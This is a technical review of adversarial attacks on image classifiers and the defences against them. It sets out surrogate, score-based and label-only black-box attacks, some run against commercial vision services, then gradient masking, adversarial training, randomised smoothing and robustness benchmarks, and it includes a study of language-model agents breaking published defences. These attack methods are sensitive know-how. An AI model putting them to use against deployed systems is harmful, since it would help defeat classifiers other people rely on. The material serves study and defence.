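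The review also argues that membership rarely reveals a sensitive fact with certainty. If the training set covers only part of a population, a record that matches the target's known details might belong to somebody else, and if it covers everybody, the target's membership is already known. The argument is strongest for coarse records such as age and postcode. It is much weaker when an attacker has a patient's scan and wants to know whether it was in a training set of scans from people who all have the same disease.

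Attacks are still improving. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares a record's likelihood ratio with those of records known to be outside the training set, and combines the comparisons into one score. It reports true-positive rates more than 25% higher than strong earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. The attacker can also draw on the data distribution and copy the target's architecture and training method. If the 25% gain is relative, it would raise the true-positive rate in the example above from 1% to 1.25%. With one member in a hundred candidates, about 11% of positive verdicts would then be correct, instead of 9%.

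## 2016 to 2020: fooling a classifier without seeing its internals

An attacker who has copied a model's weights can compute input gradients without querying the original again. Deep networks are hard to copy exactly, but between 2016 and 2020 researchers found that adversarial images made using a crude imitation often fool the original. An attacker who can send many queries doesn't need an imitation and can instead estimate gradients from the target's scores, try random changes and keep the ones that help, or follow the decision boundary using only labels.

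### A surrogate trained on the target's answers

Szegedy and colleagues had noticed that a perturbation computed on one network often fools another, which researchers call transfer. Biggio and colleagues' limited-knowledge attacker relied on it, but first had to collect a training set. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, described an attacker who starts with very few pictures and sees only the target's labels:

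1. Collect a small set of suitable pictures, such as ten of each digit, and choose an architecture for the surrogate.
2. Ask the target to label every picture in the set.
3. Train the surrogate on those labels.
4. From each picture x, make a new picture x + λ · sign(∂Fₖ/∂x), where Fₖ is the surrogate's confidence in the label k that the target gave to x.
5. Add the new pictures to the set and return to step 2.

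After a few rounds, the attacker computes perturbations on the surrogate, for example with the fast gradient sign method, and submits the altered images to the target.

The fourth step uses an input gradient to choose queries, moving each picture in a direction in which the surrogate's output changes quickly. The attacker learns more about where the boundary lies from the target's labels for these moved pictures. When the researchers chose queries with random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn, probably because noise doesn't resemble the pictures that the target classifies. The set doubles in each round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. Making new pictures from only a random sample of 400 in the later rounds reduced the number of queries for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600.

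Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers that three online services, MetaMind, Amazon and Google, had trained automatically on MNIST digits. The researchers had uploaded the digits but couldn't see or choose the details of the models. With ε = 0.3, the MetaMind classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the altered digits when the surrogate had started from 150 MNIST test digits, and 78.72% when the surrogate had started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. The Amazon and Google classifiers mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94% after only 800 queries each.

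These rates include digits the classifiers would have mislabelled anyway, about 5% for MetaMind and 8% for the other two. The perturbations were also larger than the plainly visible ones Goodfellow and colleagues had used on MNIST. The Amazon model was a logistic regression, which is easy to imitate and fool.

The attack is a rough form of model extraction, used to make the classifier mislabel images. The better MetaMind surrogate labelled 81% of test digits correctly, compared with 95% for the service's own model. A more accurate copy isn't necessarily more useful to the attacker. In a traffic-sign experiment, perturbations from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two surrogates with 71%. To cause wrong labels, an attacker needs a surrogate whose gradients point in roughly the right direction, though the lower accuracy would matter to someone who wanted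 to sell the copied model.

### Estimating the gradient one pixel at a time

An attacker who sees confidence scores can measure the target's gradient directly, one pixel value at a time, as in face inversion. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did this with central differences:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ ( f(x + h eᵢ) − f(x − h eᵢ) ) / 2h,

where h is a tiny amount and eᵢ is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. This takes two queries per pixel value:

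- 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 picture (3,072 values)
- 301,056 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values)
- 536,406 for the 299 by 299 pictures that Inception v3 takes (268,203 values).

That is the price of one gradient, and an iterative attack may need hundreds.

For f, Chen and colleagues used a version of Carlini and Wagner's objective. The original compares raw scores, which a service usually doesn't reveal, so they replaced each raw score with the logarithm of the confidence score. The differences between classes stay the same, because the logarithm of a softmax output is the raw score minus a constant that is the same for every class, and the constant cancels when the attacker subtracts one class's score from another's.

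ZOO saves queries by updating only 128 pixel values at a time instead of measuring the whole gradient. On ImageNet, it also searches for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit the picture, which reduces the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. The table compares ZOO with Carlini and Wagner's attack, run both with the target's weights and on a surrogate. Each cell gives the success rate and the average L2 size of the perturbation.

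| Attack | CIFAR-10, chosen label | ImageNet, any wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, with the weights | 100%, 0.38 | 100%, 0.37 |
| ZOO, with scores | 96.8%, 0.40 | 88.9%, 1.20 |
| Carlini and Wagner, on a surrogate | 5.3%, 5.74 | not tested |

On small pictures, attacks that used only the classifier's output scores worked almost as well as attacks that used its weights. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues stopped each ZOO attack after 1,500 updates of 256 queries each, or 384,000 queries, and the perturbations were about three times as long as those computed with the weights. For one difficult picture, a bagel that the attack tried to make the network label "grand piano", ZOO first succeeded after 15,227 updates, or about 3.9 million queries.

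### Random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, needed far fewer queries because they changed all the pixels at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies or NES, draws a random direction u, with an independent bell-curve value for each pixel value, and compares the scores on either side of the picture. If g is the true gradient, then for a small σ

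( f(x + σu) − f(x − σu) ) / 2σ ≈ g · u.

The attacker multiplies this number by u and averages the results over several directions.

Suppose a picture has two pixel values and the gradient of the loss is g = (3, 1). A direction u gives the estimate (g · u)u. For u = (1, 1), g · u is 4 and the estimate is (4, 4). For u = (1, −1), g · u is 2 and the estimate is (2, −2). The average of the two estimates is (3, 1), which equals g. Each estimate is also useful alone, because a small step along it changes the loss in proportion to (g · u)², which is never negative.

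With n directions and d pixel values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(n/(n + d)). For a CIFAR-10 picture, 25 directions take 50 queries and give a cosine of about 0.09. A short step along that estimate raises the loss about 9% as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient, but uses less than 1% of the queries needed to measure the true gradient. The attacker can therefore take a step after only a few queries, instead of precisely measuring a gradient that will be out of date after that step.

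Such a rough direction is enough when the perturbation can be relatively large. Ilyas and colleagues allowed an L∞ size of 0.05 on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner, who had access to the model's weights, had needed an average of only 0.006 to obtain a randomly chosen label, so an attack with the larger limit could succeed even if most of the change didn't help.

The attacker uses the estimated gradient in projected gradient descent. Ilyas and colleagues tested this attack on Inception v3 with random target labels, under three levels of access to the model.

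| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the attacker could see all the scores, the median attack took about 2% of the queries that ZOO's formula requires for a single full gradient. When only the top label's score is visible, the attacker can't track the target class's score as it rises from near zero, so the attack starts from a real picture of the target class and gradually brings it closer to the original picture while keeping the target label on top. When no scores are visible, the attacker adds small random noise to many copies of the current picture and uses the share that get the target label as a substitute score. Each substitute score takes 50 queries instead of one.

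Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that didn't publish a list of its labels and returned scores for only some of them. They made it label a photograph of skiers "dog", with a score of 91%, using a perturbation of L∞ size 0.1. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that this one picture took about 20,000 queries.

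Another company, Clarifai, charged $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 with all the scores and about $6,500 with labels only. The attack still worked when the scores were hidden, but it needed about 230 times as many predictions.

### Random changes that help

The attacker doesn't have to estimate a gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that picks a random direction from a set of perpendicular ones, then adds it to the picture or subtracts it, depending on which makes the correct label less probable. If the loss is nearly linear, one of the two almost always helps. Because the directions are perpendicular, 100 steps of equal length produce a perturbation only 10 times as long as one step.

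*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack of the same name, which changes a small square of pixels at a random position and keeps the change if the loss improves. The L∞ version moves the changed values up or down to the edge of the budget, as in the fast gradient sign method. The squares shrink as the attack proceeds. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) explains that the square shape suits convolutional networks, whose filters respond to patches of neighbouring pixels.

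On ImageNet, the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier L∞ attack of this kind. On standard benchmarks, it also succeeded more often than some attacks that used the classifier's weights. A random change can skip over places where the local gradient is misleading.

### Walking along the boundary

The label-only NES attack uses 2.7 million queries partly because it queries images far from the decision boundary. There, every slightly changed copy of an image gets the same label, so most answers are uninformative.

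The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), searches along the classifier's decision boundary. It starts from a picture that the classifier labels differently from the original, however different the two look. The attacker proposes a random step along the boundary followed by a small step towards the original, and keeps the result only if the label still differs. The perturbation shrinks over many such steps. The attack uses rejected proposals only to adjust its step sizes.

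HopSkipJump, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses the rejected points too. It repeats three operations:

1. Binary search. The attacker queries the midpoint between the original and the current wrongly labelled picture, keeps the half of the line that contains the boundary, and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.
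2. Estimating the normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary. From the boundary point, the attacker takes many tiny random steps u. Each counts as +u if the label is wrong and −u if it is correct, and the average points roughly into the wrongly labelled region.
3. A jump in that direction, followed by a new binary search towards the original.

A two-pixel example shows why the distance falls. The original picture is at (0, 0), in arbitrary units, and every picture with a first value above 3 gets the wrong label. The attacker starts at (6, 8), and binary search leads to (3, 4), at a distance of 5. A jump of 5 along the normal, (1, 0), leads to (8, 4), and searching back towards the original leads to (3, 1.5), at a distance of 3.35. After another jump, of 3, the search ends at (3, 0.75), at a distance of 3.09. The smallest possible perturbation has length 3.

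At the decision boundary, an attacker learns nearly as much about direction from a label as from a score. For a CIFAR-10 image and a locally flat boundary, 100 labels give an estimate whose cosine with the true normal is about 0.14. An NES attacker who uses 100 score queries on 50 pairs gets a cosine of about 0.13 with the gradient. The label-only attacker also needs extra queries to return to the boundary by binary search after every jump.

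*HopSkipJumpAttack* reports using significantly fewer queries than several earlier label-only attacks. *Back in Black* (2021), which compares attacks that have no access to a model's weights, reports that HopSkipJumpAttack also achieved smaller median perturbations and higher success rates than the Boundary Attack. Later attacks have reduced the number of queries further. *ADBA* (2024) compares two candidate directions without searching for the exact boundary along each, and reports using fewer queries than four leading label-only attacks on six ImageNet models.

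HopSkipJump's efficiency is consistent with Nelson and colleagues' exponential lower bound for L2 because the attack doesn't guarantee a near-minimal perturbation on deep networks. Other researchers later used the same boundary search in extraction attacks that infer training-set membership and recover model weights.

### How well perturbations transfer now

An attacker who can't query the target at all has to craft the perturbation on a separately trained model, called a surrogate, and rely on it to transfer to the target. Researchers have proposed more than a hundred ways to improve transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared them using the same 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures and an L∞ budget of 16/255. In most tests the surrogate was ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The targets included other convolutional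 networks, five defended systems, and vision transformers such as ViT, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate.

The table gives the share of pictures that each model mislabelled, in per cent, when any wrong label counted.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
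| The same with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 47.6 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 60.9 |

The basic iterative method succeeds on almost every picture against the surrogate but fits the perturbation too closely to that one network. Better attacks avoid this in different ways. Momentum attacks carry part of each step's direction over to the next, MEF searches for perturbations that still work after small further changes, and OPS combines many transformations of the picture with random perturbations. Using several surrogates also helps. A simple momentum attack fooled ViT on 32.2% of pictures when it used four convolutional networks together, compared with 14.5% when it used ResNet-50 alone.

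Even the weakest attacks score close to 40% in the last column. The measure counts every wrong label, so the adversarially trained model probably mislabels most of the pictures in that 40% without any attack. If so, OPS adds about 20 percentage points and the basic iterative method adds almost nothing.

Transfer is much less reliable when the attacker wants a particular label. An attack called SU always obtained the chosen label on the surrogate, but only 2.8% of the time on Inception v3 and 0.9% on ViT. The best attack on average, L2T, reached 79.4% and 41.5% on the same models. Against the adversarially trained model, OPS succeeded on 45.2% of pictures, while every other targeted attack succeeded on at most 0.3%. Transfer to commercial services is even harder to predict, since the attacker may not know what data they were trained on. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai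 in which only 18% of the targeted examples transferred from an ensemble of ImageNet models.

Wang and colleagues also found that many claims of progress were based on weak comparisons. An attack called VMI-FGSM averages 52.7% across all the models, but two later attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, average 36.3% and 39.9%. Researchers proposing new attacks had left out strong competitors or compared their method with a weaker type of attack. Some had also tested perturbations in floating-point form, without the rounding that happens when an attacker saves a picture as a file, and had not reported how much extra computation their attacks took.

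The benchmark also has weaknesses. Its averages include the surrogate, ResNet-50, where success is nearly automatic. ResNet-50 alone accounts for 7.7 points of SU's 10.8% average for targeted attacks. The budget of 16/255 is also four times RobustBench's budget for ImageNet, so the high transfer rates don't apply to perturbations of the usual size.

The choice of surrogate may matter as much as the choice of attack. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 models to study whether adversarial training makes a network a better surrogate. They argue that tests of a robust model should also measure how well perturbations made on it fool other models, because publishing the robust model could help people attack the others.

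### What the weights add

An attacker doesn't need white-box access to fool an image classifier. Attacks have succeeded using only the classifier's output scores, using only its predicted labels, and without querying it. Square Attack doesn't even need an estimate of the input gradient.

Having the weights makes the attack faster and more reliable. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack took about 10 seconds per picture with the weights, while ZOO took almost four minutes without them. An attacker with the weights can also check whether a picture will work before submitting it, whereas one who relies on transfer has to guess.

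An attack that uses the target's own gradients sometimes does worse than one that uses a surrogate's. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on perturbations of size 0.15 and attacked it with perturbations of size 0.3. The fast gradient sign method succeeded on 10% of digits with the network's own gradients and on 39% with a surrogate's, because the training had made the network's local gradients misleading. But someone who has the weights can also train a surrogate or run a random search, and can do so on a private copy without paying for queries or alerting the owner.

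Secrecy therefore protects a model mainly by forcing attackers to send queries, which the owner can charge for, limit and inspect. Papernot and colleagues point out that attackers can spread their queries over many accounts, and an attacker who already has a good surrogate doesn't have to send any.

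## 2015 to 2026: defences and how much robustness has been gained

Keeping the weights secret slows attackers down but doesn't stop them, so researchers have mostly tried to build classifiers that withstand an attacker who knows everything about them. Many of these defences failed when other researchers retested them, because they had made the input gradient useless to the standard attacks but left the pictures close to the decision boundary. Adversarial training has withstood retesting much better. The best networks built on it label about three quarters of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly under the standard attacks, compared with none for an ordinary network.

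### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015. It uses a softmax that divides every raw score by a temperature T before exponentiating, so a high T gives less extreme probabilities. The designer trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second network at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities, and sets T to 1 when the second network is put into use. According to Carlini and Wagner, the defence cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%.

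The protection came from rounding tiny probabilities to zero. Suppose T is 100 and the second network learns to assign a probability of 0.99 to the correct one of two classes. The gap between the raw scores is then 100 × ln 99, or about 460. When T goes back to 1, the wrong class's probability becomes e^(−460), about 10⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy loss and its input gradient are then also zero, so an attack that follows the gradient doesn't change the image.

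The decision boundary lies where the two raw scores are equal, whatever the temperature. Carlini and Wagner's attack compares raw scores directly, so its gradient doesn't vanish, and it succeeded on both distilled and ordinary networks. An attacker could also keep the gradient from vanishing by dividing the raw scores by 100 again.

### Three ways to hide a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose designers had argued, without a mathematical proof, that they were robust against white-box attackers. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design prevents gradient attacks from working properly. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the perturbation budgets that the designers had chosen.

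A defence "shatters" gradients when it contains a step that has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces a pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues got around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real defence to compute the prediction but replaces that step with a smooth function to compute the gradient.

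For example, suppose a defence rounds a pixel value to the nearest tenth, the score is 10 times the rounded value minus 4.5, and a positive score means "cat". A pixel value of 0.54 rounds to 0.5 and scores 0.5. The true slope there is zero, but if the attacker pretends that rounding does nothing, the slope is 10, and the attacker correctly concludes that the pixel value should go down. At 0.44 the value rounds to 0.4, the score is −0.5 and the label changes. The attacker should make this substitution only when calculating the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it for the prediction, the attack became much weaker or failed.

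Randomised defences produce "stochastic" gradients, which differ each time the attacker computes them. One such defence enlarges a 299-pixel-wide picture by a random amount and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 combinations. At each step, the attacker only needs to average the gradients from a random sample of these combinations, a method called Expectation over Transformation. The defence's designers had dismissed an attack on a large number of combinations as computationally impossible. Against another defence, which randomly switches off parts of the network, averaging ten gradients per step reduced accuracy to zero. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks.

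The remaining form, vanishing or exploding gradients, occurs when a defence runs a long computation before classifying. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to replace the picture with a more probable one nearby. Backpropagation through hundreds of successive operations gives gradients that are far too small or far too large. Because this step's output is close to its input, BPDA works here too, with the attacker computing gradients as if the step left the picture unchanged. The attacker can also avoid differentiating through the defence by searching only among pictures that it would leave unchanged.

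The table shows accuracy under attack, as the designers reported it and as Athalye and colleagues found it.

| Defence | Dataset | Reported | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing, cropping or rebuilding the picture | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
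| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust than adversarial training alone, which gave about 50% accuracy at this budget. The combined network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a better one. Defense-GAN was the one defence that the attack broke only partly, succeeding on 45% of digits. It replaces an MNIST digit with the nearest one that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues argue that this idea gives no protection, because the generative model can itself produce adversarial digits. They attribute the remaining accuracy to the defence's imprecise search for the nearest digit.

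They also list symptoms that should make a designer suspicious:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- An attack without access to the weights does better than one with access.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.
- An attack with no budget at all still fails on some pictures.

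*Auto-ART* (2026) reports an automatic test that flagged 11 of 12 defences known to mask gradients, although with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

All these defences failed against attackers who had the model's weights. The designers had assumed that such an attacker would differentiate the function they had built, but the attacker can instead use the gradients of another function that leads to the same decision boundary.

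### Adversarial training

Two of the nine defences did not hide gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues, whose version became the standard, choose the weights that solve

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximise over δ in S: J(x + δ, y; θ) ].

In the inner problem, the attacker searches for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, and in the outer problem, the designer searches for weights that keep that loss low. For each batch of training pictures, the designer uses projected gradient descent to perturb the pictures, then updates the weights on the perturbed versions.

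For a two-class linear classifier with score z = w·x + b and an L∞ budget ε, the fast gradient sign method solves the inner problem exactly and lowers yz by ε Σ|wᵢ|. The designer therefore minimises the average of

ln( 1 + e^(−(yz − ε Σ|wᵢ|)) ).

Roughly, training now gives a pixel weight only if the pixel contributes more to the correct answer than an attacker can take away. Suppose that, averaged over the training pictures, a pixel contributes 0.02 per unit of weight in favour of the correct label. With ε = 8/255, an attacker can take away 0.031 per unit of weight, so training pushes the weight towards zero. Because the pixel carried some information about the label, ignoring it makes the classifier slightly less accurate on ordinary pictures.

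Adversarial training has lasted because new attacks have reduced its robust accuracy only slightly. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% and found none of the symptoms above. In 2020, RobustBench tested the Mądry network with a stronger set of attacks and measured 44.04%. Four other defences published in 2019 and 2020 scored less than 2% in the same ranking.

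Adversarial training commonly uses ten attack steps per batch. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that each training step then takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training with the one-step fast gradient sign method takes less computation, but robust accuracy can collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one-step training gave 61.58% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255. At 8/255, the network still labelled 84.89% of ordinary pictures correctly, but its robust accuracy was zero. Adding noise before the single step prevented the collapse and gave 41.65% robust accuracy.

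Robustness to one kind of change also does little against others. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) compared defences on CIFAR-100 against L∞ perturbations and against an attack that shifts the picture's colours. A method that combines several norms kept 25.5% accuracy against the L∞ attack but only 2.9% against the colour attack. Another kept 4.7% against L∞ and 30.3% against the colour attack. Their own defence, which sends each picture to a part of the network that specialises in the suspected type of attack, kept 13.6% and 37.4%. This was a better balance, but its L∞ accuracy was about half that of the multi-norm method. Training for robustness can also make a network reveal more about its training data.

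### A guarantee from random noise

Robust accuracy is only an upper bound, but randomised smoothing provides a proven guarantee. Researchers derived such a guarantee from differential privacy, and Cohen and colleagues (2019) then found the largest radius the method can guarantee.

The owner takes any classifier f and runs it on many noisy copies of a picture x, each made by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier outputs the label that f gives most often. Suppose f gives label A to a share p of the copies, where p is more than half. The question is how far an attacker can move x before A loses its majority.

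The noisy copies form a cloud centred on x. When the attacker adds δ, the whole cloud moves by δ, and some of it may leave the region that f labels A. Nobody knows the shape of that region in a deep network, so the proof assumes the worst shape possible. At a point z, the density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original one is

exp( (δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖₂²/2) / σ² ).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The region that holds a share p of the original cloud and as little as possible of the moved one consists of the points with the lowest ratios. These points lie on the near side of a hyperplane perpendicular to δ.

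Write Φ(t) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The flat surface is then at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The attacker's change brings the centre of the cloud closer to it by ‖δ‖₂, so the share of copies still labelled A is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

It stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

This region is the worst case, so the smoothed label cannot change within L2 distance R. If σ = 0.25 and 90% of the noisy copies get label A, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and R ≈ 0.32. To reach the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5 with the same σ, 97.7% of the copies must get label A.

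The guarantee holds even against an attacker with all the weights and unlimited computing power. However, the owner can only estimate p by sampling, so each guaranteed prediction takes a great many runs of the classifier. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get label A, the owner can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.99993, which limits the guaranteed radius to about 3.8σ. The guarantee also covers only the label's stability, so the label may still be wrong.

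Randomized smoothing works poorly against L∞ perturbations. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.74, which is too large for the method to guarantee the label when the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.25. With σ = 0.5, at least 99.975% of the noisy copies would have to get the same label, even though the noise is half as large as the full range of pixel values. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label within an L2 distance of 0.5 for 49% of pictures.

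### AutoAttack and RobustBench

For defences without a proof, somebody has to choose the attacks, and designers had often chosen weak ones. AutoAttack removes most of that choice by running four attacks with fixed settings, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size
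- a targeted Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio
- a targeted version of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which extends DeepFool
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If two attacks each fool the classifier on 50 out of 100 pictures, and 40 of those pictures are common to both, together they fool it on 60, so robust accuracy against the two is 40%.

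The difference of logits ratio addresses the problem that made distillation look strong. In its basic form, it is the correct class's raw score minus the highest other raw score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest raw scores. If the correct class scores highest, raw scores of 5, 3 and 1 give 2/4 = 0.5, and so do scores of 500, 300 and 100. Scaling up all the raw scores therefore no longer weakens the gradient. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, covers cases where the gradient is useless for other reasons. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes adding a gradient-free attack as the standard remedy for gradient masking.

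AutoAttack can give a much lower robust accuracy than projected gradient descent alone. The best one-step training method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* had a robust accuracy of 51.31% under 50 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.43% under AutoAttack. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack is about as good as a careful evaluation by hand. The network that led RobustBench in late 2020 had a robust accuracy of 65.87% under its designers' own attacks and 65.88% under AutoAttack.

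A fixed set of attacks is suited to testing only some classifier designs. RobustBench accepts classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop. These rules closely match the three forms of obfuscation. According to the project's documentation (mirrored by Ecosyste.ms), defences that break the rules often only make gradient attacks harder, except those with provable guarantees. Croce and colleagues also invite adaptive attacks, which other researchers design for a particular defence after studying it, so that new defences aren't merely fitted to AutoAttack.

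*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, proposed a defence that adds noise to several resolutions of the same picture and combines predictions from many layers of the network. They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, without any adversarial training. Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr then found that the randomness and the method of combining predictions had masked the gradients. They removed most of the reported robustness with standard adaptive techniques.

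Experts need time to design such attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether language models could design them from a defence's published code. One agent broke 75% of the defences simplified into textbook exercises but only 13% of the real ones, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Messy research code was a large part of the difficulty. AI systems have become much better at programming since early 2025, so current systems would probably break more of the defences.

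### Current scores

The top entry for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which adds an operation before each activation function in a network that has already undergone adversarial training. If an internal value is close to its average over the training set, the operation replaces it with the average. With an average of 2.0 and a threshold of 0.1, a value of 2.07 becomes 2.0, while 2.3 is unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them.

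The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Classifier | Ordinary pictures | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top of RobustBench, late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

On ImageNet, Amini and colleagues' best network correctly labels 78.80% of ordinary pictures and 62.12% under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255. These were still the top scores on RobustBench when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the ranking in July 2026, although the ranking's newest entries were from 2024.

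There is some reason to doubt the last improvement. Amini and colleagues' operation has a slope of zero near the average, so they add it only after training to avoid blocking the gradients that training needs. It can also block an attacker's gradients, as thermometer encoding did, and make a network seem more robust than it is. Testing with Square Attack gives some protection against this error, but an attack with BPDA would be a more direct test. The earlier records of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 59.56% on ImageNet, from networks without the operation, are safer figures.

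Measurements of robustness are less settled when attackers may change only a few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that two established L0 attacks failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as a stronger combination of attacks did on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 networks.

### More data and larger networks

Much of the progress since 2020 has come from scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their 73.71% network on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic pictures from generative models, although CIFAR-10 itself has only 50,000 training pictures. To plan this, they trained networks of many sizes and fitted the loss under attack to a formula,

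loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. B and E are smaller when the synthetic pictures are more realistic. The fit implied that N and D should grow at about the same rate and that the previous record network was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million parameters then reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for a network with 267 million parameters trained with the same amount of computation.

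The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. Training their record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, nearly a billion times fewer, so the exact plateau is uncertain. The slow growth is better established. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) also found that extra computation helps adversarial training less than ordinary training, although they had trouble reproducing some of the leading methods exactly.

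The test itself may account for part of the shortfall. AutoAttack caused Bartoldson and colleagues' network to mislabel 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can interpret images, tried to label the altered versions. By the team's criteria, 727 no longer showed the original object clearly enough, and for 39% of those the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label. If people labelled the other 7,371 test pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

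The human sample was very small, only three people from the research team, and the attack had targeted the network rather than them. Even if their results are taken at face value, unclear pictures account for only about 28% of the network's errors. Excluding those pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, likewise conclude that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

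### The accuracy that robust networks give up

Papers on robust networks usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but rarely give the accuracy of an ordinary network for comparison. Bunzel made that comparison for all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. The table gives the average difference in accuracy on unperturbed pictures, in percentage points. The last column includes only robust networks for which there is a published accuracy for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture.

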